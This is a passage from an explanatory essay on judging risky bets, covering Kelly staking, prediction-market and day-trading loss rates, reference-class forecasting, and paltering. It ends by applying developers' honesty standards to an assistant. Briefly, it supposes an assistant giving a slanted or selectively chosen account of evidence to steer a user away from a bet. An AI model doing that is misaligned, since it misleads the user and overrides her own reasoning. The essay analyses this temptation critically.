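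*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether an investor could have profited on Kalshi by following various forecasts. No model based on polls would have profited in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly would have in races for individual House districts, where the contracts were six days old and few people traded them. Betting against Kalshi's prices on the basis of Polymarket's would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, and doing the reverse would have earned 23 cents per dollar in the governors' races. Two markets that disagree can't both reflect all available information, so an assistant that makes the market-price argument should check how heavily the contract is traded and its price on other markets.

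### Losing often and losing on average

The base-rate argument is that most people who trade such contracts lose money. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports this of one election. Such losses matter only as evidence that people in the buyer's position tend to misjudge their chances or pay too much, since they do not make the bill any less likely to pass.

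The share of people who lose is also a poor guide to whether a bet is worth its price. If 40-cent contracts are priced perfectly, 60% of buyers will lose, but as a group they will break even before fees. If 95-cent contracts win 94% of the time, nearly every buyer wins, but the group still loses money. An assistant therefore needs to base any warning to a buyer on what people like her earn per dollar staked.

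### From the experts' failures to the user's

"Experts fail at this, so you will too" is a reasonable inference if the user is answering the same question as the experts with no better information or method. The man who wants to quit his job to day-trade nearly meets that condition. He is predicting short-term price movements from public data that professionals also have and can usually act on faster.

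The inference weakens when the user knows something that the experts don't. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 markets in which users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, asked about their own futures. A typical question was whether the user would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. The users asking about themselves supplied 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, while in markets about outside events the person who opened the market supplied 9%.

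Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the prices with a formula based on earlier markets, but this improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The main problem was that the prices poorly distinguished the goals people would reach from those they would miss, and the people themselves held much of the missing information. A career change is partly a bet on the user's own conduct, so the user may have evidence that no expert has. But Chen and colleagues also review laboratory research in which people were too optimistic about their own plans and observers were less so, which suggests that a user can be better informed than everyone else and still be overconfident.

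The inference also fails when the user's question differs from the experts'. Tetlock's experts did worst on questions three to five years ahead, whereas the bill's deadline is months away. The experts also had to give accurate probabilities, while the buyer only has to judge correctly whether the chance is above or below the price. Their main fault was overconfidence, and a person can allow for that by staking less.

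### How much to stake

The usual formula for choosing a stake is the **Kelly criterion**, which John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. It gives the share of a person's money that makes the money grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose the buyer stakes a share *f* of her money on contracts that cost *c* and that she believes will win with probability *p*. If the bill fails, she keeps 1 − *f* of her money. If it passes, her money is multiplied by 1 + *f*(1 − *c*)/*c*. Because results multiply from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these two numbers:

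*p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *c*)/*c*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the stake at which this is highest:

*f* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

The numerator is her perceived advantage, and the stake is zero when *p* is no higher than the price. The results for a contract at 40 cents are as follows.

| Chance that the bill passes | Kelly stake | Total funds for which $10,000 is the Kelly stake |
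|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | $15,000 |
| 60% | 33% | $30,000 |
| 50% | 17% | $60,000 |
| 44% | 7% | $150,000 |
| 40% | nothing | none |

An overconfident user can lose money even when she is right to bet. Suppose the buyer makes a series of bets at 40 cents, believes each has an 80% chance of winning, and stakes 67% of her money every time. A win doubles her money and a loss leaves a third of it. If the true chance is 60%, she might win six bets out of ten, which would leave her with 2⁶/3⁴, or 79%, of what she started with. She had an edge of 20 points on every bet but lost money because she staked too much. If she had staked 33% each time, the same six wins and four losses would have more than doubled her money.

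The formula is limited as advice because it assumes the stated probability is true. Gu and colleagues construct a bet with three possible outcomes in which a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses an average of 28 cents per dollar by following the formula. It also assumes a long series of bets, and the buyer may make only one. According to *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024), Kelly himself remarked that if the betting stops early, the best strategy depends on how the gambler feels about "being broke or possessing a fortune".

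The stake should also be calculated as a share of the buyer's total wealth, not just of the money in a betting account. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that someone with enough wealth outside the account can rationally stake far more of it than the formula gives. An assistant therefore can't tell whether $10,000 is too much without asking what else the buyer has. If the $10,000 is most of her wealth, even the formula's stake at 80% confidence is probably more than a cautious person would want to risk on a single event.

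### Moving the estimate towards the price

The buyer could accept that the market probably knows more than she does and still disagree with it. One way to do this is to average her estimate with the price, giving her own view a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*p*′ = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*c*

Her perceived advantage becomes *p*′ − *c* = *w*(*p* − *c*), so her Kelly stake shrinks in proportion to *w*. With equal weights, her 80% estimate becomes 60% and her stake falls from 67% to 33% of her funds. If she gives her own view a quarter of the weight, her estimate becomes 50% and her stake 17%. Her adjusted estimate stays above the price as long as she gives her own view any weight, so trusting the market more reduces her bet but does not reverse it.

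Many gamblers stake a fixed fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as moving one's estimate towards the price. The AI trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability is only an estimate. If the buyer followed that rule, she would stake as much as the full formula recommends for a probability of 50%, instead of her 80%.

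The right weight depends on how much evidence the user and the market each have. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, under certain statistical assumptions, it equals the user's share of the total evidence, measured in comparable cases. If the buyer's knowledge is equivalent to 10 cases and the market's to 90, her weight is 0.1, her adjusted estimate is 44%, and she should stake 7% of her funds. They also suggest raising the weight after being right and lowering it after being wrong, but a user can do this only if she keeps a record.

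Fees can turn the bet into a losing one when the weight *w* is very small. Kalshi charges 0.07 × *c* × (1 − *c*) per contract, rounded up over the whole order. On 25,000 contracts at 40 cents, the fee is $420, or about 1.7 cents each. The broker Robinhood charges a flat 2 cents per contract, according to InGame (2026). With a 2-cent fee, the buyer's adjusted estimate has to exceed 42% for the bet to have a positive expected value. Since *p*′ = 0.40 + 0.40*w*, the expected value is negative when *w* is below 0.05.

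The gap between buying and selling prices can raise that threshold. If the lowest offer is 40 cents and the middle of the market is 38 cents, the buyer should move her estimate towards 38%. With the same fee, she would then need to put a weight of almost 0.1 on her original estimate. An estimate from someone who has only read the news about the bill might not deserve that much weight.

### What would reverse the bet

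The purchase is a mistake only if the buyer's estimate falls below her break-even point. A record showing that people as sure as she is are right less often than the price implies could lower it that far. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, but events they called 90% likely still happened about 70% of the time, well above the 40% implied by a price of 40 cents. At 75 cents, the same record would be enough to reverse an expert's bet.

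The most relevant record is how often events happened when the buyer said 80% and the market said about 40%. The market often roughly agrees with her when she says 80%, and those predictions tell her little about this one. If fewer than 42 in 100 of the events on which they disagreed this way happened, she should not buy at this price, and if the number is low enough, she should consider buying the opposite contract. Few users will have enough such cases to tell.

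The other thing that could reverse the bet is a better-informed seller. The buyer's 80% forecast puts the odds that the bill passes at 4 to 1, and her 40% break-even point corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. To bring her down to break-even, the offer to sell at 40 cents would have to be six times as likely to exist if the bill is going to fail as if it is going to pass. If she had started at 60%, a ratio of 2.25 would be enough, so a moderately confident user should worry more about who is selling.

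Sometimes the person on the other side of a bet has inside information. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* announces charges against a soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using secret information about the timing of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Fortune (2026) reports that he placed 13 wagers. Anyone who bet against him could have reasoned well from public information and still had almost no chance of winning. The case is also a warning to any user whose confidence comes from confidential information.

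Such cases probably explain little of ordinary traders' losses. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and judged that inside information was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' profits. The successful traders posted offers and waited, while the unsuccessful ones accepted other people's offers. The regular offer-makers in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled and very little by reselling beforehand. Many of them are probably professionals, since the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) describes most participants as competing against professional traders.

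Posting her own offer would get the buyer a better price but would not remove the problem. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Paul Tetlock (2008; not the psychologist Philip Tetlock) found that posted offers on an earlier exchange lost money on average when other traders accepted them while news was arriving. If the buyer offers 38 cents and someone accepts just after a committee meeting, the seller may know something about the meeting that she doesn't. An assistant can ask her why anyone would sell to her at this price. If she can't answer, she should give her own estimate less weight.

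### Ruin and irreversible bets

A person can go broke on bets that are clearly in their favour, even when they know the odds. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) describes an experiment in which 61 finance students and young professionals each received $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, which they were told came up heads 60% of the time. A player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads would have had a 95% chance of reaching the $250 maximum. Only 21% reached it, and 28% lost practically everything. Eighteen players staked all their money on a single flip.

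The Kelly formula never gives a stake of 100% on an uncertain event. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) explains that a loss would leave nothing, and zero has no logarithm. If each bet has a true 80% chance of winning, someone who stakes everything on ten bets in a row has an 89% chance of going broke. Proportional staking avoids complete ruin, but three losses in a row at the 67% stake would leave the buyer with only about 4% of her money.

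How sure the buyer needs to be also depends on how much of her wealth she stakes. If she has $100,000 and judges the result by the logarithm of her wealth, staking $10,000 at 40 cents makes sense when the chance of winning is above 43%. If she has $20,000, the chance must be above 55%. If the $10,000 is all she has, she would have to be certain of winning. An assistant could truthfully tell a buyer with $20,000 that the chance she puts at 80% may really be 50%, and that at 50% the bet is too large for her, though it would be good for someone with $100,000.

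Resigning from a job is harder to scale down than an order for contracts, but the day trader can make a smaller bet by continuing to trade in his spare time and seeing whether his profits last. If he quits and his employer would take him back in six months, he risks about six months' pay. He risks far more on the same eight months of evidence if he could never get a comparable job again, so the unreliability of his forecast matters much more in that case. It is a reason to negotiate a leave of absence or wait for more results, which may serve him better than giving up the idea.

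### Capped losses and large gains

Some bets risk a fixed, bearable loss for an occasional gain many times as large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking an evening course leaves a worker one unit of well-being worse off if a new profession fails to grow and nine units better off if it does. The course breaks even at a 10% chance of growth. A worker who puts the chance at 40% could be badly overconfident and still be right to enrol, and experts who call that growth "unlikely" might agree with the decision. Telling this worker that nobody can predict the job market gives no reason to skip the course, because the bet doesn't require an accurate forecast.

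A bet with a capped loss can still be overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) pooled all the money spent on such contracts and estimated a loss of 19 cents per dollar, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no loss. When they grouped related contracts and weighted each event equally, buyers gained 4 cents per dollar.

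Even a good long shot justifies only a small stake. If a contract that pays $1 costs 5 cents and the true chance is 10%, the buyer is paying half of what it is worth, and the Kelly stake is about 5% of her funds.

### Declining is also a bet

The consequences of refusing a bet also depend on the future. If the bill's true chance is 35%, the contract buyer saves money on average by declining. If it is 55%, declining costs her an average of $3,750 before fees on the 25,000 contracts she would have bought. She may still prefer to keep her money safe, but that is a preference about risk, which she could have even if forecasters were excellent.

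Buying insurance is a bet that loses money on average, but it can still be the cautious choice. Suppose a household has $350,000, of which $300,000 is the value of its home, and the home has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. A policy costs $450, while the average loss it covers is $300. In a typical year 999 policyholders in 1,000 get nothing back, so "most people who make this bet lose" is true. The policy is still worth buying by the logarithmic measure behind the Kelly formula, because declining it means betting most of the household's wealth that the house won't burn down, in order to save $450.

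The pension saver is in a similar position. Continuing to pay in is a bet that they will live to retire in an economy where savings still matter, and stopping is a bet against that. If nobody can foresee the economy thirty years from now, both forecasts are weak. In the earlier invented example, the saver should keep paying in unless they are more than 90% sure that AI will transform the economy in time, because stopping would cost them so much if they were wrong.

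## Which base rate fits this user?

Most people who day-trade or use prediction markets lose money, and an assistant can truthfully say so to a user who is about to do either. What this implies for the user depends on whom the researchers studied, what they counted as a loss, and how the user differs from the people studied.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate was in that range, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

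The written estimates came from the **inside view**, which builds a forecast from the details of the case, such as the plan and the chapters already drafted. The **outside view** starts from the results of similar cases, called the **reference class**. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky described a five-step way to combine the two in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how its results were distributed, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates usually predict results and moves the estimate towards the class average. The less predictive such estimates are, the further it moves.

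Suppose someone opening a café expects first-year sales of $300,000, while similar cafés average $200,000. If owners' forecasts had no relation to their results, the corrected forecast would be $200,000. If the correlation between forecasts and results were 0.3, it would be $200,000 + 0.3 × $100,000, or $230,000. This is the same calculation as averaging an estimate with a market price, except that the average for similar cafés replaces the price.

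Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a budgeting method called **reference class forecasting**. Planners collect similar past projects, work out how far each one overran its estimate, and set the new budget from that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes an early use on a tram line in Edinburgh, which planners expected to cost £255 million before contingencies. Half of earlier rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%, so a budget of £357 million had an even chance of covering the cost, and £400 million had an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million, so the outside view was closer than the planners' estimate but still far too low.

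An assistant that tells the day trader only that 97% of day traders lose money has stopped at Kahneman and Tversky's second step. It has not estimated this trader's chances or considered how reliable such an estimate would be.

### Whom the loss rates describe

The 97% figure comes from *Day trading for a living?*, in which Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti studied everyone who began day trading stock-index futures in Brazil between 2013 and 2015 and persisted for at least 300 days. BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would’ve Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* puts that group at 1,551 people, of whom 1.1%, or about 17, earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. But 19,646 people had started, so more than nine in ten stopped before 300 days, and the 97% does not describe them. LeCompte, in *Day Trading a Bust?*, mistakenly applies the 3% who made money to all 19,646, and an assistant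 that relied on his summary would repeat the mistake.

The share of successful day traders can fall as they trade more days even if none of them gets worse, because a small disadvantage eventually outweighs luck. The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019) reports such a fall and concludes that people got worse with practice. But if a trader's average daily loss is a tenth of the standard deviation of his daily results, his chance of being ahead is 46% after one day, about 10% after eight months and about 4% after 300 trading days, even though he trades equally badly throughout.

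India has a larger and newer count. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, by Patankar and Rath (2026) of SEBI, the country's securities regulator, uses brokers' records covering about 90% of the individuals who trade futures and options on Indian shares and share indices. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of these 7.9 million people lost money on the positions they closed, after transaction costs. Before costs, 82.1% lost money, so costs wiped out the gains of almost a third of the people who were ahead. Over two years, 91.0% lost money. The yearly rate was about 91% the year before, but Patankar and Rath warn against treating the fall as an improvement, because a fifth of the traders had left the market.

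For someone leaving a job to start a business, the usual base rate comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. About one new business in five closes within a year, and about half close within five years. But closing a business isn't the same as losing money on it. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, reported in 2003 that about a third of owners whose businesses had closed considered them successful at closure. An assistant that says "half of new businesses fail" is therefore presenting a closure rate as a failure rate.

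Loss rates for prediction markets vary the most. The Defiant's *84% of Polymarket Traders Are Losing Money, New Research Finds* (2026) reports the highest, and Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) reports one of the lowest. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* gives the rate that Akey and colleagues found, while Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports what users said in a survey.

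| Source | People and period | Share losing |
|---|---|---|
| The Defiant | 2.5 million Polymarket wallets | 84% |
| Scripps News | Users answering a survey, 2026 | nearly 80% |
| Roosevelt Institute | Kalshi users, by the company's own account | nearly 75% |
| BeInCrypto | 2.4 million Polymarket users since 2022 | 68.8% |
| Pew Research Center | 11,989 active Polymarket accounts over six weeks in 2026 | 56% |
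| CBS News | Polymarket accounts betting on the 2026 US midterm elections | more than half |

Three of the researchers behind the 68.8% figure have also published a lower one. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), they said that about 40% of users were in profit, so at most 60% were losing money.

Most of these losses are tiny. The typical account in Pew's sample lost less than $2. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* describes a Bloomberg count of 2 million wallets in which almost half gained or lost less than $10. The contract buyer, who wants to put $10,000 on a bill, has little in common with people trying out a website. Among Pew's most active accounts, which made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained more than $1,000.

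Losses per dollar are more useful to her. The Roosevelt Institute estimates that Kalshi users who accepted other people's offers lost $583.5 million, or less than 2%, on trades worth over $32 billion. It also cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of what they bet. At these rates, the average loss on a $10,000 order would be between $180 and $800. Almost two-thirds of the Kalshi losses came from sports, so these figures may not fit someone betting on legislation.

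### One user, many classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual belongs to countless classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the **reference class problem**. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But a person may belong to two narrow classes that each have published figures, with none for people in both. In the Indian data, 81% of traders over 60 lost money, and so did 66% of people trading futures. Those two figures don't determine the loss rate for a 65-year-old who trades futures.

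Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Their beliefs are useless as a guide to action unless they respond to evidence, and then they must still choose which facts about the trader to take into account. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional. The trader has one chance of losing given that he trades futures and another given his age, and no further number is simply "his chance". "You have a 97% chance of losing" is therefore incomplete, whereas "97% of the Brazilians who persisted for 300 days lost" is a fact that he can compare with his own situation.

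The contract buyer could take a base rate from people who trade such contracts or from bills like the one she is betting on. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in the US Congress become law, but nearly all of those that pass both chambers do. The bill's current stage can therefore change her estimate far more than any statistic about traders. However, other traders know the stage too, so the price of 40 cents probably reflects it already.

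Hardly any reference class fits the pension saver. Economies have rarely changed as much as the saver expects, but most past technologies are the wrong comparison if AI is more like the industrial revolution than the smartphone. Someone who already holds a view on AI can easily pick the class that supports it. An assistant should say that no good base rate exists here, rather than choose one and present it as neutral.

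### The day trader's record

The man who wants to resign and day-trade has eight months of profits to set against the base rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much they should count. Take 10,000 people like the Brazilians who persisted. At a base rate of 3%, 300 of them are profitable traders and 9,700 are not. Suppose that 60% of the profitable traders could show a record like his, and that 5% of the others could show one through luck. Then 180 profitable traders and 485 unprofitable ones have such a record, and his chance of being profitable is 180 out of 665:

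0.03 × 0.60 / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

The record has raised his chance of success ninefold, though he is still more likely than not to lose. An assistant that repeats "97% lose" after hearing about the record is ignoring strong evidence.

The result also depends on the reference class. Throughout the table, the same record is twelve times as common among successful traders as among the rest, and only the group and the outcome change. The American figure comes from a 2003 study of day traders by Jordan and Diltz, which Patankar and Rath cite.

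| Group and outcome | Base rate | Chance after the record |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian futures day traders who persisted, earning more than the minimum wage | 1.1% | 12% |
| The same traders, making any profit | 3% | 27% |
| Indian derivatives traders, making a profit in the year to March 2026 | 12.3% | 63% |
| US day traders, making any profit | 33% | 86% |

If the base rate is 12%, resigning is a bad idea for almost anyone with a decent salary, but at 86% it could be reasonable for someone with savings who could find another job. The assistant's advice could therefore depend entirely on which study it happened to use.

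None of the rows fits him completely. The American traders bought and sold shares, as he does, while the others traded futures or options. But Jordan and Diltz found that their profits were related to movements in the Nasdaq share index, so some of the winners may have owed their success to the market. The Indian and American rows count everyone who finished the period ahead, including people who were lucky and would lose later, so they overstate his long-run prospects. The first row matches his need to live on his profits and his plan to trade every day, but it describes another product in another country more than ten years ago.

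An assistant could give him the first and last rows and explain why they differ. It should put more weight on the first, since a small profit would not replace his salary.

### What makes a record credible

The 5% in the calculation was an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In the earlier example of a trader with a small daily disadvantage, about 10% were ahead after eight months. Using 10% instead of 5% lowers the chance that the user is a profitable trader from 27% to 16%. Suppose he tried five methods, each with a 5% chance of looking this good by luck, and mentions only the best. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the 60% for profitable traders stays the same, his chance of being one of them falls to about 8%. The assistant therefore needs to know about any accounts he closed and methods he abandoned.

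Survivorship also affects who asks an assistant whether to resign and trade full-time. People who lost money for eight months rarely do, so most users who ask will have good records. The calculation already allows for this if the 5% is accurate, because it compares traders who won by luck with traders who won by skill. Impressions from online forums are still skewed, because the lucky traders post there and the others have left.

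Even the best record in a large group can owe a lot to luck. The top trader in the study by Chague and colleagues averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, the standard error of that average is about $150, so $310 is roughly two standard errors above zero. If all 1,551 traders had been breaking even in expectation, about 28 of them would have finished at least that far above zero by chance.

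Traders also misread their own records. LeCompte's *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?* summarizes research on 39,744 Brazilian day traders. Their decisions to quit were associated with their win rate and whether their last day had been profitable, but not with their overall profitability. A person who takes many small gains and a few huge losses can win on most days and still lose money, so a user's claim to be right 70% of the time is no substitute for a broker's statement showing the total after costs.

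Past results help somewhat to predict later ones. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean, 2014) ranked day traders in Taiwan by one year's returns. The top 500 earned about 0.38% a day after fees the following year, but fewer than 1% of all the day traders were skilled enough to make money reliably. The evidence from prediction markets is weaker. Akey and colleagues found that traders' monthly results persisted modestly, but thought this might reflect which accounts stayed in the sample rather than skill.

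A record of losses hardly distinguishes one trader from another when nearly everyone loses. Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that about 90% of Indian traders who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost again the next year, which is close to the rate for all traders. A long and complete record of profits is more informative.

### Should a confident person defer?

Philosophers and forecasters disagree about how far a person should let the outside view overrule their own reasoning. The philosopher David Christensen argues for modesty with the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic in the past, who split a restaurant bill and get different answers, $43 and $45. Neither should favour their own answer just because it is theirs. Gregory Lewis extends this reasoning in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), arguing that people should generally give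 their own judgement no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge.

The argument is strong when the user's only evidence is feeling sure. Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners in the 1980s, and 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better. A third considered success certain. Many of the owners whose businesses later closed must have felt the same way, so the feeling is a poor guide to who would succeed.

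Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, argues against general modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks the right amount of deference depends on whether anyone stands to gain by correcting a mistake. If a large company's shares are obviously underpriced, many people can profit by buying them, so an amateur should not expect to find such an error. But outsiders can't profit by fixing a central bank's mistakes, and the bankers may not suffer for them. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he counts the country's improvement after the bank changed course as evidence that they were right. He also objects that modest people can still pick whichever reference class suits them, so modesty does not remove their own judgement from the answer.

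His examples are ones in which he believes he was proved right, so they can't show how often people who reason this way are wrong. His test is still useful. It counts against the day trader, because many well-paid people gain by being the first to find errors in short-term share prices. A nurse who wants to start a business because she has seen patients struggle with a service that no local firm provides well does better on the test, since her competitors may have had no reason to notice the problem.

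In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo says he thinks the term "outside view" causes trouble because people now use it for many methods besides reference class forecasting, including deferring to experts, extrapolating a trend and distrusting ideas that sound strange. People then trust some of these methods more than they should because another has succeeded. Flyvbjerg's results with construction costs, for instance, don't justify dismissing the pension saver's belief because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method instead. An assistant that did so would have to say "97% of this group lost" or "most economists disagree", and the user could then examine the claim.

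Much of the dispute comes down to Kahneman and Tversky's fourth step, judging how well a person's own estimate predicts the result. If it predicts nothing, the user should adopt the class average, but ignoring an estimate that predicts well throws away information. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments favour combining the estimate with the class average. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their written explanations tended to be more accurate, and Tetlock and Gardner advise starting with a base rate and then adjusting it for the details of the case. Neither the finding nor the advice establishes how large the adjustment should be for someone with no record of scored forecasts.

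### What to ask before quoting a rate

Before quoting a loss rate to the day trader, an assistant should ask what he trades, whether he borrows to trade, and how much he needs to earn, because the answers determine which studies resemble his case. It should then ask for his total result after costs, across every account and method since he started, and how he would have done by holding the shares. If the market rose by a fifth in those eight months, his profits may have come only from owning shares.

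The assistant should ask the contract buyer what stage the bill has reached, how bills at that stage have usually fared, and whether she has traded on legislation before. It should ask someone starting a business how much they would lose if the business closed, since the share of businesses that close doesn't measure their owners' losses.

Before citing a rate, the assistant should know whom it describes, what period it covers, and whether "losing" means a net loss. If it doesn't, it should look these up or leave the rate out. If two reasonable reference classes would lead to opposite advice, it should give the user both rates. It should also ask what knowledge or ability the user has that most people in the class lacked. "I've studied the charts carefully" is a weak answer, because many of the people who lost had studied them too.

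## When is a true remark about forecasters misleading?

An assistant can get every figure right and still leave a user with a false belief. If it tells the contract buyer that political experts barely beat chance, it fairly describes the average expert in Tetlock's study, but she will probably conclude that her own forecast about this bill is close to worthless, which the study doesn't show. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published honesty standards that apply to such a remark.

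### What the developers ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, which the company also uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should not try to create a false impression by any means, including technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implications. Claude should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

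The constitution still leaves Claude some choice about what to emphasize. In one of its examples, a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time. Choosing this kinder truth is acceptable because it doesn't leave the owner with a false belief.

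OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, in its October 2025 version, told models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering (OpenAI, 2025). A separate rule forbade deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Another required the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. For example, two identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, one from Mike and one from Maria, must get the same score.

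OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). A larger revision on October 29 based the guidance on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Approaching questions objectively is still a strong default, and the model should not adopt a point of view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

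Under one new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may raise things that a user would want to consider on reflection, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant that expects the contract buyer to regret her order can therefore tell her so, but it should not select evidence to produce the decision it thinks she would reach.

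Both companies allow one-sided argument when a user asks for it. In an example from the 2025 version of the Spec, a user says taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind, and the approved reply argues for taxes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. If the day trader says "talk me out of this", the assistant can give him every argument against resigning and none in favour, because he knows he is hearing only one side. But the contract buyer asked how to place an order, so she will take anything the assistant adds about forecasters as a fair summary.

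These documents state aims, which OpenAI says its models do not yet fully meet. The documents also give little help with hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when the principles conflict. They can conflict when a user is about to stake her savings, because an assistant might think that a slightly slanted account of the evidence would protect her.

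### How true statements mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people convey more than they say. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy post. The letter says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers assume that the teacher is trying to be helpful and would have praised the student's philosophy if possible, so they conclude that the student is bad at it.

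A user reasons about an assistant in the same way. If she asks about a bill and the assistant mentions political experts, she assumes that their record applies to her bill. If it mentions only their failures, she assumes that there were few successes worth mentioning. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel such a suggestion. An assistant that mentions the average expert could remove most of the false impression by adding one sentence saying that skilled forecasters do much better.

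Psychologists call it **paltering** when someone uses true statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino, Norton and Schweitzer, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiation. In one scenario, a buyer asks whether a used car has had any problems. The seller knows that it sometimes fails to start, but replies truthfully that it started without trouble last week in freezing weather. In a pilot study, more than half of the business executives admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations.

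People who paltered tended to excuse themselves because every word was true, while the people they misled focused on the false belief they had been given. Palterers got better deals than honest negotiators, but they were more likely to reach no deal and to damage their reputations if the other side found out. Targets judged paltering most harshly when it came in answer to a direct question. Harvard has since revoked the tenure of one of the five authors over data in other papers, so the results should be treated with some caution.

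Unlike a car seller, an assistant that warns a user off a bet has nothing to sell. People may more readily forgive a misleading truth when the speaker meant to protect them, but the experiments didn't test that. The finding about direct questions probably still applies. If the contract buyer asks, "Can anyone predict whether a bill will pass?", and the assistant mentions only Tetlock's finding about the average expert, she has more reason to feel cheated than if it had made the same remark unprompted.

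**Selective evidence** consists of true facts that someone has chosen because they favour one conclusion, while leaving out relevant facts against it. To see how far it can move a listener, suppose the pension saver thinks it equally likely that wrong forecasts about AI have been too optimistic half the time or nine times in ten. The assistant describes three wrong forecasts, all too optimistic. If it had picked them at random, the chance of getting three such cases would be 0.5³ in a balanced record and 0.9³ in a lopsided one. The second is 5.8 times as large, so the saver would be right to be about 85% sure that the record is lopsided.

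But if the assistant would have looked for three over-optimistic forecasts whatever the record was like, it could have found them either way. The examples are then equally likely in both cases, so they aren't evidence for either, and the saver should stay at 50%. The saver will move towards 85% anyway, because they don't know how the assistant chose the examples.

### An argument against everything

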